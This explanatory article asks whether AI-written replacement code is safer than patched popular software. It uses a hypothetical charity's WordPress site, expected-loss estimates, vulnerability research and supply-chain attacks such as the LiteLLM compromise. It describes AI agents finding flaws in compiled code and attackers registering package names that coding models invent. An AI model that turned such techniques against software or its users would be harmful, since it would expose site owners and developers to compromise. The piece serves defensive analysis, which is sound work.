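# Is AI-written code safer than popular software with known vulnerabilities?

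## What the comparison is between

Coding agents are language models that read files, run commands, and write and test code over many steps. They have made it cheap to produce from-scratch code, meaning a program newly written for one owner or purpose. Some organisations now use such code to replace products that thousands or millions of others run. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described developers building substitutes for subscription software within hours, according to The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks*.

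People disagree about what this does to security. Supporters say that attackers study popular software because one flaw gives them access to many systems, whereas nobody has studied a program with a single user. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, calls such programs "differently vulnerable". Critics answer that language models repeat common programming mistakes and that rewriting software discards years of fixes. According to Computer Weekly, the NCSC's technical leaders consider vibe coding (accepting AI-written software without reading the code closely) an "intolerable risk" for many organisations at present, but also see in it "glimpses of a new paradigm".

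### A published flaw in a popular product

Suppose a small charity runs its website on WordPress, the most widely used software for publishing sites. The site takes donations and stores a list of donors. On 17 July 2026 the WordPress project released version 7.0.2, which fixes two flaws that together let a stranger take over a site without logging in. The charity's only technical volunteer reads about the flaws and considers replacing the whole site with a smaller one written by an AI.

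The two flaws are vulnerabilities, meaning that an attacker can use them to do something the software's owner did not allow. They are listed in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), as CVE-2026-60137 and CVE-2026-63030. A CVE number identifies one particular vulnerability, while a number from a related catalogue, Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), identifies a type of weakness. Many CVE records can involve the same type, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* of MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the CWE list. CVE-2026-60137 is an SQL injection, a very old type in which outside input changes the query that a program sends to its database. CVE-2026-63030 is an error in how WordPress handles batches of requests. If the charity drops WordPress, it removes the faulty code behind CVE-2026-60137, but it could easily end up with a different SQL injection.

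Version 7.0.2 is a patch, a change to the code that removes a vulnerability. Before its release, the two flaws were zero-days, vulnerabilities that the software's maintainers do not know about or have not yet fixed. The charity's site had both, and nobody there could have known. The flaws are now known vulnerabilities, meaning that someone has described them publicly, in this case with CVE numbers and a patch.

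The site's attack surface is all the places where an attacker can send it input or otherwise affect it. The *attack surface* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, also includes the points where an attacker could get data out. For the charity, the attack surface is the public pages, the search box, the login form and the interface through which other programs send requests. An attacker could reach the July flaws from the open internet without a password. Most WordPress sites also use plugins, and all of them need the PHP language and a database. These are dependencies, outside code that a program includes or needs to run, and they have their own vulnerabilities and patches.

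### Leave it, patch it or replace it

The charity can keep running the old version of WordPress, install the patch, or replace WordPress. The usual question, whether new code is safer than popular software with known vulnerabilities, doesn't distinguish patched sites from unpatched ones, which are in very different positions.

Unpatched sites became much more dangerous on the evening the patch was released, because anyone could compare the old code with the new and see what had changed. *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026), from RSOC, a security centre at UT Austin, puts the first attacks about an hour and a half after the release. *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026), from Wordfence, which sells a WordPress firewall, dates the first probing to 23:29 UTC that day and a clear attempt at SQL injection to 13 minutes later. Over the next two days, researchers worked backwards from the patch, and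 attack code began to circulate. On 21 July the US cyber agency CISA added both flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *WordPress security advisory (AV26-723)* (2026).

A site running WordPress 7.0.2 has neither flaw. Once a patch exists, "software with known vulnerabilities" describes only the installations that have not applied it. WordPress forced automatic updates onto affected sites, so many owners did not have to decide whether to update. Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic, had advance notice from WordPress and began blocking suspicious requests the same day. Molteni, Choi and colleagues (2026) state in *Cloudflare WAF protects WordPress applications from two high-severity vulnerabilities* that this blocking only reduces exposure until the owner updates.

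Some known vulnerabilities have no patch. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) direct the organizations that assign CVE numbers to do so whether or not a fix exists, and to include products that no longer get fixes. The owner of abandoned software has no patch to install, so they can either keep using it with the flaw, perhaps behind a filter, or replace it. Replacement looks much better in that situation than in the WordPress case.

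The charity's replacement would start with no known vulnerabilities in its own code, and the CVE catalogue would probably never list any, however bad the code was. The CVE Program advises against assigning numbers to products that were never publicly available. An older version of the rules, MITRE's *CVE Counting Rules*, excluded applications that only one organisation uses, giving a "unique, custom-built system" as an example.

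The charity has to patch WordPress even if it plans to replace it. Even if an agent writes the new site in an afternoon, someone has to test it and move the donors' records across, and the old site stays online in the meantime. The charity should patch now and consider a rewrite afterwards, so the fair comparison is between the rewrite and patched WordPress.

### What "more secure" can mean

Calling one program more secure than another can mean several things, and a program can do well by one of these measures and badly by the rest.

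The plainest meaning of "safer" is that the software has fewer flaws. That number depends heavily on the amount of code. NCSC research, reported in ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses*, finds that defects per line have stayed roughly level while the amount of source code in systems doubles every 42 months on average. A replacement with a tenth of the code could have fewer flaws than the original even if it had several times as many per line. The number also falls with patches and rises with new features. The July flaws, for example, affect only WordPress 6.8 and later, so they came in with newer code. A flaw in a private program stays until the owner has someone look for it, and the owner may have no one who can. The security practitioner Lenny Zeltser warns that when the builder of a vibe-coded tool changes jobs, the tool often stays in use with no one responsible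 for patching or retiring it.

Alternatively, the flaws may be harder to find. Anyone can download WordPress and read its code, but an outsider normally has no copy of the charity's private code. This advantage probably shrinks with time. Finding an unknown flaw and turning it into a working attack has typically taken specialists months or years, and AI systems are starting to automate parts of that work, as the British defence think tank RUSI notes. Popular software has hidden flaws too, and some people may know about them before the public does. RUSI cites earlier research by RAND in which zero-day exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after someone privately discovered them.

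The comparison also depends on how likely an attack is. Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports the NCSC's comparison for 2025 of more than 40,000 new CVE numbers with about 400 vulnerabilities that CISA newly listed as exploited, of which around 40 were zero-days when first attacked. That is roughly one exploited flaw for every hundred new CVE numbers. It is surely an undercount, since CISA can list only attacks that somebody noticed, and flaws in private programs rarely appear in such data. Still, a published flaw is far from certain to lead to a break-in. The odds can also change overnight, as they did for WordPress in July.

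A program might also be more secure if a successful attack on it does less harm. The July flaws could give an attacker full administrative control of a site. A replacement that stores the same donor list and has the same access to the server puts the same things at risk, and the harm tends to grow as more records are stored. A plain set of pages with no donor list would put much less at risk, but the charity could get most of that benefit without a rewrite by taking the list out of WordPress.

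### A rough expression for risk

NIST treats risk as typically a function of how bad an event would be and how likely it is. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security, multiplies the two. For this comparison it helps to split the likelihood into parts:

expected loss = exploitable flaws × chance that an attacker finds each one × chance that the attacker uses it on this installation × damage

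The numbers in the table are invented. They cover one year, with damage of £100,000 from each successful attack. The two July flaws count as one because an attacker uses them together. The table gives the replacement twice as many undiscovered flaws as WordPress. That seems a reasonable guess given results like those from Georgetown University's CSET, which found bugs in almost half the code snippets that five older models wrote.

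| | Exploitable flaws | Chance an attacker finds each | Chance of use on this site | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published flaw in WordPress | 1 | 100% | 50% | £50,000 |
| Undiscovered flaws in WordPress | 10 | 4% | 5% | £2,000 |
| Undiscovered flaws in the replacement | 20 | 1% | 50% | £10,000 |

Unpatched WordPress has both kinds of flaw, so its expected loss is £52,000. Patching removes the published kind and reduces the expected loss to £2,000. The replacement's expected loss is £10,000, which is about a fifth of the unpatched site's and five times the patched site's.

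If the chance that an attacker finds each flaw in the replacement is 0.1% instead of 1%, the replacement's expected loss drops to £1,000, which is lower than even that of patched WordPress. The two expected losses are equal at 0.2%. Much of the argument between supporters and critics is about how likely attackers are to find each flaw, and most of the rest is about the number of flaws, shown in the adjacent column.

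Slow patching can also reverse the result. The £2,000 figure holds only if the charity updated before anyone attacked. If there was an 8% chance that an attacker got in first, the figure for the patched site rises to £10,000, no better than the replacement. The charity faces that risk again with every urgent patch. The NCSC expects a surge of urgent patches as AI speeds up the discovery of flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*.

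The expression is crude. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, examined a similar formula that US agencies used for terrorist attacks and found limitations that can make it a poor guide to where to put protection. One problem with any such product is that its factors depend on each other. Someone who finds a zero-day in WordPress has millions of sites to choose from, which is why the table uses 5%. Someone who finds a flaw in the charity's private code has almost certainly been looking at the charity's site already, so the table uses 50%. Giving the replacement both a low chance of discovery and a low chance of attack would wrongly treat the two as independent.

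Adding up flaws one at a time also misses how they combine. The SQL injection flaw in WordPress was rated "high" by itself, but an attacker needed the second flaw as well to take over the site. The inputs are mostly guesses. OWASP, whose method scores factors such as ease of discovery from 0 to 9 and averages them, admits to "quite a lot of uncertainty" in the results. The unpatched site's £52,000 is so far above the other totals that it would still rank last after most changes to the table, though those changes would alter the order of the other two.

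### The code underneath

A program written from scratch still runs on other people's code. The charity's new site needs an operating system, a web server, a language runtime (the software that executes programs in a given language) and probably a database. An agent will usually also add some libraries (packages of ready-made code) for tasks such as payments or logins. If the site stays on the same server, flaws in the shared layers add about the same amount to every total above, so they don't change the order. But flaws in new libraries add only to the replacement's total.

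A program with no CVE numbers of its own can still contain known vulnerabilities through the libraries it uses. When several products are vulnerable because they share the same faulty code, the CVE Program requires a single number for all of them. A published flaw in a payment library can therefore affect both the charity's private site and a commercial product that includes the library. The commercial vendor can tell its customers and send them an update, but nobody will do that for the charity. The volunteer has to know which libraries the agent chose, watch for new CVE numbers against each of them, and install the fixes.

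## The case for code that attackers have not studied

In the charity example, the private replacement is safer than patched WordPress if an attacker has less than a 0.2% chance of finding any given flaw in it. Supporters of from-scratch code think the chance is often that low, mainly because an attacker would lose money by looking.

### What a flaw is worth to an attacker

Most of the work of finding and exploiting a flaw is the same whether a program has one user or a million. Someone has to learn how the program fits together, find a mistake in it, and build an exploit, a working attack that uses the mistake. Building the exploit takes a median of 22 days, according to a RAND study that Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) cite in *Vulnerability Abundance*.

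Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, express the attacker's position as a formula:

value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

Suppose an attack costs £10,000 and each victim brings in £200 (both figures are invented), so the attacker needs 50 victims to break even. If 100,000 sites run a vulnerable plugin and the attacker reaches one in a hundred, the income is £200,000. The charity's private site brings in only £200, so attacking it loses £9,800. The private site is probably easier to break, since fewer people have tested it, but attacking it would have to cost fifty times less just to break even. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less.

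Attackers may pass up a profitable attack if a better one is available. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) describes exploit kits, which are packages of ready-made attacks that criminals trade. Criminals used these kits in millions of attacks, yet in later years each kit held only three or four exploits, and attackers used the same exploits for almost two years before replacing them at scale. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos estimate that fewer than 6% of published CVEs are ever exploited, and they link exploitation to the software's market share.

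Honest researchers, like attackers, have more incentive to study large projects. These may pay them tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars for a serious flaw, as Carlini and colleagues note, while small projects often have nobody to report one to. A flaw in a private program can therefore go unnoticed by attackers and researchers for years, even if the code is poor.

Under the formula, owners are protected when an attacker would gain little from them. Carlini and colleagues contrast attackers who seek many victims at little cost each with those who spend heavily on a single valuable one, such as a bank. Breaking into a bank's private software could repay the £10,000 many times over. The formula also doesn't account for spies, activists and other attackers who aren't after money.

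The case also depends heavily on the cost of an attack staying high. In the example, the charity becomes worth attacking once that cost drops below £200. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, a 2026 essay by a veteran of the field, argues that a shortage of expert attention has been protecting unglamorous software and that AI agents are about to end the shortage.

### Schneier on instant software

In his April 2026 essay, Schneier applies similar reasoning to "instant software", programs that an AI writes on demand for one person, organisation or network. Outsiders usually have no copy of the code to analyse. Attackers also have less time to exploit flaws in some of these programs because they exist only briefly, such as a spreadsheet tool that someone deletes after an afternoon.

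Schneier also expects the variety of code to help defenders. Attackers can normally use one flaw against many targets, but they would have to find a new flaw for each target if every target ran different code. Repairs may also be simpler, because the owner of a one-off program can fix it alone, while fixing a flaw that several products share often requires all their vendors to cooperate.

But defenders also benefit when many people use the same software. In Schneier's optimistic scenario, they pool what they find, so one discovery protects everyone who uses the affected software. Nobody else uses the charity's program, so nobody else's discovery will lead to a fix for it. Variety therefore removes economies of scale for defenders as well as attackers. That's a good trade for an owner whose current software nobody maintains, but a much worse one for a WordPress user, who would lose the shared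 fixes.

Schneier himself expects a lot of instant software to stay on networks for a long time, and if people upload it to shared tool libraries, attackers can download and study it. He also says that such software is currently "generally filled with vulnerabilities", because models write insecure code and the people using them don't understand security. His essay is a deliberately hopeful forecast, and its case for new code depends partly on models getting much better at writing it.

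Unfamiliar code also gives no protection against an attacker who tricks a member of staff or steals a password, and Schneier expects attackers to turn to these methods as software improves. Many attackers already get in without using new flaws. jericho.blog's *Vulnerability Research Isn't Cooked; It's Burned Beyond Recognition* (2026) points out that professional testers still routinely take over company networks with "old favorite methods".

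### The honeymoon effect

The main evidence that attackers' familiarity with code matters is older than AI coding. Ordinary bugs turn up fastest just after a release, then more slowly as users report the obvious ones and developers fix them. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) examined whether vulnerabilities follow the same pattern.

The researchers collected release dates for 700 versions of 38 popular products, including Windows, Red Hat Linux, Firefox and the Apache web server. They matched these dates with more than 30,000 vulnerabilities disclosed between January 1999 and January 2008. The vulnerability records came from the CVE list, the US National Vulnerability Database and over 200,000 security bulletins. The researchers kept only flaws with a demonstrated practical exploit.

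For each version, the researchers counted the days from release to the first publicly reported vulnerability, which they called the honeymoon period, and the days from the first vulnerability to the second. The honeymoon ratio is the first number divided by the second. For example, if a version came out on 1 January and its first two flaws became public on 11 April and 31 May, the honeymoon lasted 100 days, the next gap was 50 days, and the ratio is 2.

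Clark and colleagues found a ratio above 1 in 431 of the 700 versions, or 62%. The share would be about half if people found flaws at a steady random rate, and less than half if vulnerabilities behaved like ordinary bugs. The median ratio was 1.54, and 1.8 for major releases alone. Individual honeymoons lasted from one day to more than three years.

| | All | Open source | Closed source |
|---|---|---|---|
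| Versions | 700 | 508 | 171 |
| Median honeymoon | 110 days | 115 days | 98 days |
| Median honeymoon ratio | 1.54 | 1.23 | 1.48 |
| First flaws that also affected an earlier version | 77% | 83% | 59% |
| Median honeymoon, counting versions released with an already public flaw | 83 days | 89 days | 60 days |

These figures are not quite consistent. The open-source and closed-source versions add up to 679, and the overall ratio is higher than the ratio for either group, which is very unlikely for a median of the two combined. Both groups' ratios are still above 1, so the effect probably holds, but 1.54 may overstate it.

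Clark and colleagues found that in 77% of cases, the first flaw reported in a new version was inherited from an earlier one. People had missed it there, so it can't have been especially easy to find. Flaws in new code had nearly twice the honeymoon ratio of inherited ones. Clark and colleagues concluded that attackers have had plenty of time to study mature code, and that this is a reason against reusing it.

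About a fifth of the first flaws were already public when the new version came out. Including them lowered the median ratio to 1.0, the value expected if flaws were discovered at a steady rate. A rewrite that includes an old library with a published flaw could lose its honeymoon period in the same way.

They concluded overall that, early in a product's life, the discovery of vulnerabilities depends much more on attackers' familiarity with the product than on the quality of its code. In *Blood in the Water*, Clark, Blaze and Smith looked for the same pattern outside software. One of their examples is the Needham-Schroeder protocol, a published method for two computers to establish a secure connection. After a long quiet period, a researcher published an attack on it in 1995. Four more followed the next year and another four the year after. The protocol's design was public throughout, so secrecy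 can't explain the quiet period.

A later study, *Moving Targets* (Clark, Collis and colleagues, 2014), compared the frequently updated version of Firefox with the version that changed more slowly. The faster schedule did not produce higher vulnerability rates, and attackers took time to exploit the new, unfamiliar code. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of different products, because both versions came from the same developers and shared most of their code.

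### How far this carries over to a private program

The 2010 study supports the idea that unstudied code gets a grace period. It provides much less evidence about how long the charity's grace period would last, or whether it would make up for worse code.

Every product in the study was widely used. Professional developers wrote both the old and new versions, so the quality of the code probably didn't change much between them. Critics of AI-written code expect a large drop in quality, and the study can't show that attackers' unfamiliarity with the code would outweigh it.

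Clark and colleagues also counted public reports rather than attacks. Someone may have been secretly using a flaw long before anyone reported it. The measure doesn't work for a private program such as the charity's site. Nobody publishes the site's flaws, so its honeymoon would appear to last forever, even if attackers broke in every month.

The researchers had no measure of what attackers knew, so familiarity was itself an inference. They suggested that the first flaw might help people recognise similar ones, that the tools for finding it might make the next search easier, or that news of it might attract more attackers. They left the choice between these explanations to later work. A simpler possible explanation is that a new version has few users at first and isn't yet worth attacking. If so, the charity's site would benefit permanently from running code that few others use.

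A private program could have a longer honeymoon than the products in the study. Many people were looking for flaws in those products from the day of each release, yet the median honeymoon across all 700 versions was 110 days. Perhaps nobody will ever look for flaws in the charity's site.

Attackers could now learn an unfamiliar program much faster, though. A person may need weeks to understand one, while an AI agent can read a small one in minutes. Parts of the program may also be familiar already if it relies mostly on common libraries and contains the mistakes that a popular model usually makes.

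A program's honeymoon also ends as attackers learn its code. A post about the study on DSHR's Blog (2014) discusses systems for preserving digital archives, which have to run for a very long time on little money. Their operators can't afford major rewrites while the code is still new to attackers. Cheap AI rewriting might change that. Clark and colleagues had suggested that automatically varied code could give old software "a second honeymoon". An owner could have an agent rewrite a program every year, but each rewrite would introduce new flaws and discard any repairs to the previous version.

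### The monoculture argument

A software monoculture is a large number of systems running the same code, so that one flaw exposes all of them. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that Microsoft had created one. Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. An industry association that had campaigned against Microsoft's dominance published the report, although the seven authors, including Schneier, said they had reached their conclusions independently.

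"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" warned mainly of cascade failure, in which an attack spreads automatically from one machine to the next. The Nimda and Slammer worms spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same vulnerabilities. Spare computers don't help if they have the same flaw. The paper recommended using different kinds of systems, with no operating system running on more than half of the installed machines in a critical industry.

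This argument is stronger for society than for a single owner. Suppose 1,000 charities each have a 1% chance of a break-in this year. If they all run one product and a single flaw would expose them all, there is a 99% chance of no break-ins and a 1% chance of 1,000. If each runs its own program and the flaws are unrelated, around ten charities will have a break-in, and more than 25 is very unlikely. The expected number is ten either way. A government or an insurer should strongly prefer the separate programs, but any one charity has the same 1% risk in both cases. A charity benefits only if running different software lowers its own risk, which depends on the attacker's costs and profits.

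Schneier later found problems with the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). Computers that run the same operating system still differ in their settings, networks and defences. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Variety also requires money and expertise, and he thought that one system "locked down by experts" was far more secure than two set up by less expert staff. Two systems also offer little variety compared with the hundreds of kinds of potato in South America.

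AI weakens the last objection, since agents could write hundreds of different programs for the same job, though programs written by one model may share flaws. It only partly answers the objection about cost, because writing another program has become cheap but someone still has to set it up and maintain it.

A more detailed reply came out of a workshop in October 2007. The US Air Force was planning to put nearly identical software on all its desktop computers, and Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University reported on the security risks in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008). They distinguished attacks by the kind of mistake involved:

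- Configuration attacks use mistakes in how someone set up a system. A monoculture helps here, because experts can design one safe setup and copy it everywhere.
- Technology attacks use mistakes in the program itself. A monoculture makes these worse.
- Trust attacks start from one compromised machine and use the access it has to others. Variety makes these worse, because each different machine gives the attacker another set of flaws to try.

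Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to go ahead. They believed that configuration mistakes were the most common way for attackers to get in, although the workshop had no data to confirm it. They also recommended artificial diversity, which automatically makes random changes to each copy of a program without changing what it does. An exploit that works on one copy will then often only crash another.

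A from-scratch program helps mainly against technology attacks. The charity's volunteer would have to configure it correctly without the WordPress community's experience. The trust problem grows with the number of programs. If a company runs 50 private tools on one network, each with an independent 1% chance of a break-in per year, the chance of at least one break-in in a year is about 40%. The damage depends on what else the compromised tool can reach.

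Artificial diversity also gives owners some variety without a rewrite, and they keep the shared repairs. But the methods that Birman and Schneider described did not cover interpreted languages such as PHP, and changing where a program keeps its data in memory would not have stopped the SQL injection in WordPress.

### Secret code and unusual code

The code for the charity's new site would be secret, because outsiders have no copy of it, and unusual, because nobody else runs it. Code can have one of these advantages without the other. An obscure open-source project is unusual, but anyone can read its code. A private site's code is secret, but it isn't very unusual if an agent built the site in the most common way from the most common parts.

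Secrecy gives weak protection when users receive a copy of the program. Software companies often publish only the compiled version, which computers can run but people find hard to read. Schneier wrote in April 2026 that he expected AI tools to soon find flaws in such copies, and later research supports him. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) reports 39 previously unknown vulnerabilities that AI agents found in compiled Windows components. The researchers reported them to Microsoft and received $203,000 in rewards.

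*MobileCybench* (2026), by researchers at Stanford and UC Berkeley, tested agents on attacking 13 Android apps. The agents succeeded in 32.8% of attempts with the source code and 28.8% with only a deliberately scrambled copy of the app, so hiding the source made little difference. *CyberBinGym* (2026) gave agents compiled copies of a program from before and after a patch, with no description of the flaw. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6, identified the flaw in 88% of the 100 tasks. Flaws are easier to find with both copies than with one, and the agents had much more trouble turning them into working exploits.

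The charity's code would mostly stay on its own server. An attacker could send requests and study the replies, but couldn't download the program and search it at leisure. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* calls closed source the flimsiest defence because agents can read compiled code. That is a good objection for phone apps and desktop programs, but it hardly applies to a website like the charity's.

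Unusual code can slow attackers down even when they can read all of it. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports that AI agents often found flaws more easily in some versions of a codebase than in others. It proposes defending against such agents by rewriting code in natural-looking ways that preserve its behaviour. Code from a popular AI model may gain little protection this way, since it probably resembles code that other models handle well. Open-source products also had slightly longer honeymoons than closed ones, which suggests that secrecy and unfamiliarity differ.

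The usual objection to relying on secrecy is that it's "security by obscurity". The objection goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Unlike the design of a whole system, which many people may need to know, a key is small and easy to replace.

The scheduling company Cal.com closed its source code in 2026 after five years as open source. Pumfleet gave AI-driven security threats as the reason in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*. FOSS Force (2026), a news site about open-source software, replied that this was security through obscurity, which hadn't worked well in the past and wouldn't work against AI. Pumfleet had conceded that closing the code was "not a perfect solution". Anyone who downloaded the code while it was public can still study it, so the change mainly protects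 code the company writes afterward.

Kerckhoffs's principle is that a design should be safe even when others know how it works. Publishing the charity's code could still do harm, and secrecy could still be useful as an extra layer, because it can make each flaw harder to find, though it doesn't remove any.

The charity can estimate how much it depends on secrecy by supposing its code leaks. If the leak raised the chance that an attacker finds each flaw from 1% to the 4% assumed for WordPress, the replacement's expected loss would rise from £10,000 to £40,000, twenty times the figure for the patched site. The code could leak through a former volunteer's laptop or a misconfigured backup, and the charity might not find out.

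## The case for fewer dependencies and newer designs

Two arguments for writing code from scratch would hold even if the charity's code leaked. One is that a program with fewer dependencies gives fewer outsiders a way in. The other is that a new program can use a safer design that an old product couldn't adopt without breaking what its users rely on.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that lets a program use more than a hundred language models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages. Anyone who installed the latest version over the next two and a half hours also installed the attackers' code. This was a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through a dependency or tool they trust.

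SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that the attackers, a group called TeamPCP, first compromised Trivy, a tool from Aqua Security that scans software for vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's build system automatically installed the compromised version. That exposed a token for publishing new releases, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

The malicious code searched each computer for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials, and sent them to the attackers. One of the two versions ran whenever any Python program started, even if that program never used LiteLLM.

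Callum McMahon of the research company FutureSearch noticed the attack because his computer crashed. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that LiteLLM was on his machine only because a plugin in his code editor had pulled it in as a dependency of a dependency, and that a bug in the malware launched more and more processes until the machine stopped. According to InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer without the bug.

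Accounts of the attack's reach differ. PyPI reported more than 119,000 downloads and a gap of 2 hours 32 minutes between upload and quarantine. InfoQ gives just over 40,000 downloads, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the versions were live for about 40 minutes. PyPI's figures are probably the best because it runs the index. Download totals are a poor measure of how many victims there were, though, because an automated build system may download the same package many times a day. The security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 build pipelines, but described these numbers as reconstructed exposure that still needs checking.

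In October, an attacker released another malicious version of LiteLLM, which users downloaded about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. The attacker used a key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May. LiteLLM had removed the file but had not revoked the key, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. LiteLLM had rebuilt its release system with stronger checks after the March attack, but that system published the malicious version, according to Wang (2026) in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*.

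### Having a model write the function

Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and coined the term "vibe coding", called supply chain attacks "basically the scariest thing imaginable in modern software", as quoted in *Andrej Karpathy Warns of "Software Horror" After Massive Python Supply Chain Attack*. His response was to "yoink" functionality, which means having a model write the small part of a library that a program needs, then dropping the library. According to *PyPI supply chain attack via litellm and the dependency risk problem*, he limits this to cases where the logic is simple enough.

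Karpathy had already tried this in February, mainly because a library annoyed him. His project nanochat used torchao, a library whose features include training models with 8-bit numbers to save time and memory. He asked Claude to read torchao's source code and write a self-contained replacement for that feature. Five minutes later he had 150 lines of code that passed equivalence tests and ran 3% faster, according to gu-log's *Karpathy* (2026). "Libraries are over, LLMs are the new compiler", he wrote, with a smiley.

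Karpathy removed one layer of outside code, but the 150 lines still call PyTorch, the much larger library underneath. The replaced feature does arithmetic during training and takes no input from strangers, so missing a security fix there would matter much less than missing one in the charity's login form.

A week after the LiteLLM attack, someone compromised axios, a JavaScript library with 300 million weekly downloads. Karpathy found a copy on his own computer, brought in by a Google Workspace tool he was trying. His version was unaffected only because he had installed the tool a few days earlier. This time Karpathy (2026) mentioned a different remedy, saying that "the defaults of package management projects (pip, npm etc) have to change" so that one bad release doesn't spread at random to whoever installs the latest version.

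Geoffrey Huntley, a programmer, had gone further in a 2025 essay that Conffab's *what is the point of libraries now that you can just generate* (2025) quotes at length. He argues that if a function is common enough to have a trusted package, a model's training data contains enough examples for it to write the function. That data presumably includes plenty of bad examples too. Huntley makes an exception for cryptography, which he tried generating himself with "comical" results. He would also keep FFmpeg, Kubernetes, React and PyTorch, shared platforms that are valuable partly because many other people use them.

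Ben Hoyt (2026) thinks the danger lies mostly in updates. He argues in *Every dependency you add is a supply chain attack waiting to happen* that developers probably check a package before first adding it, but then accept, with little review, each later version that a tool such as Dependabot proposes. He recommends turning Dependabot off and staying on old versions until there is a need to update. He only asks developers to think two or three times before adding a package of any kind. His advice against routine updates would have been dangerous for WordPress site owners in July, when automatic updates fixed the vulnerability on many sites before their owners had heard of it.

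In *Dependencies are a Liability*, Maxime Chevalier-Boisvert recommends writing tiny pieces of logic yourself and otherwise choosing packages that have existed for some time and seem likely to last. The worry is partly about how many packages a single installation can add. Installing LangChain, a popular toolkit for building AI applications, brings in around 267 packages.

### Replacing a library used for one function

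Suppose the charity's new site lets staff download the donor list as a spreadsheet. The agent could install a large spreadsheet library that also reads uploaded files, calculates formulas and draws charts, and needs 15 other packages. Or it could write the export code itself in 30 lines. The library and the numbers are invented.

Writing the 30 lines removes 16 packages, so the charity no longer depends on the people who can publish new versions of them. It also removes features the charity never used. Ordinary flaws in those features might have done little harm, since the site never sends them any input, but a malicious release can do damage even if the program never calls its code. The programmer Ronacher mentions the more everyday benefit of no longer having to "compile thousands of lines of other people's code for a single function".

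The charity also loses the library's future repairs. Suppose someone later discovers that a donor can fill in the donation form with a name that a spreadsheet program will treat as a formula, a well-known type of weakness. The library's maintainers fix it and obtain a CVE number, and scanning tools alert every site that lists the library as a dependency. The charity's 30 lines may well contain the same mistake, but its scanner has no package name to match, so the volunteer gets no alert. chris.eidhof.nl's *Integrating Dependencies into LLM-Assisted Projects* makes the same point about pasting a library's files into a project: "You start owning the code the moment you integrate."

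As an invented example, suppose the site uses 267 packages, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of delivering malware to it. If malware would do £100,000 of damage, the expected loss is about £1,300 a year. With only 20 packages, it falls to £100, a saving of roughly £1,200. In the earlier table, each undiscovered flaw in the replacement cost £500 a year. The rewrite therefore saves money only if all the code written to replace the other 247 packages adds no more than two exploitable flaws.

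That might be realistic for date formatting and file exports, but it would be hard to achieve in code that handles logins or payments. The calculation leaves out ordinary flaws in the 247 packages, and including them would make the rewrite look better. A higher chance of malware would too, and 2026 has been a bad year for supply-chain attacks. *Yoink functionality from dependencies and avoid supply chain attacks* (kstonekuan, 2026) counts five major ones in two weeks.

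kstonekuan's tool automates the replacement. It first writes tests and checks them against the original library, then decides which dependencies to rewrite and which to keep. It keeps foundational ones even if the program uses only a small part of them. The tests help to show that the copy behaves like the original on the inputs somebody thought of, but an attacker will try others.

### What coding agents install and copy

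Agents often install packages when they could write the code themselves, contrary to what the argument for fewer dependencies assumes. "AI does seem to add dependencies that aren't needed", Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, says in LeadDev's *Axios hack exposes AI-coding's dependency problem* (2026). Bob Huber, chief security officer at the security company Tenable, adds that vibe coders don't know what these packages do or how to secure them. Both are giving impressions rather than measurements. The charity's volunteer can at least tell the agent to ask before adding a package, and can read a list of packages even if they can't read the code.

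Language models also sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Installing one usually fails, but an attacker can register a name that models tend to invent and put malware under it. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. At least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended, and 21.7% of those that open models recommended, did not exist. Those models are now old, and a current agent can check that a package exists before installing it, but that check doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, and most of the malware found there arrives as new packages, many with names that resemble popular ones.

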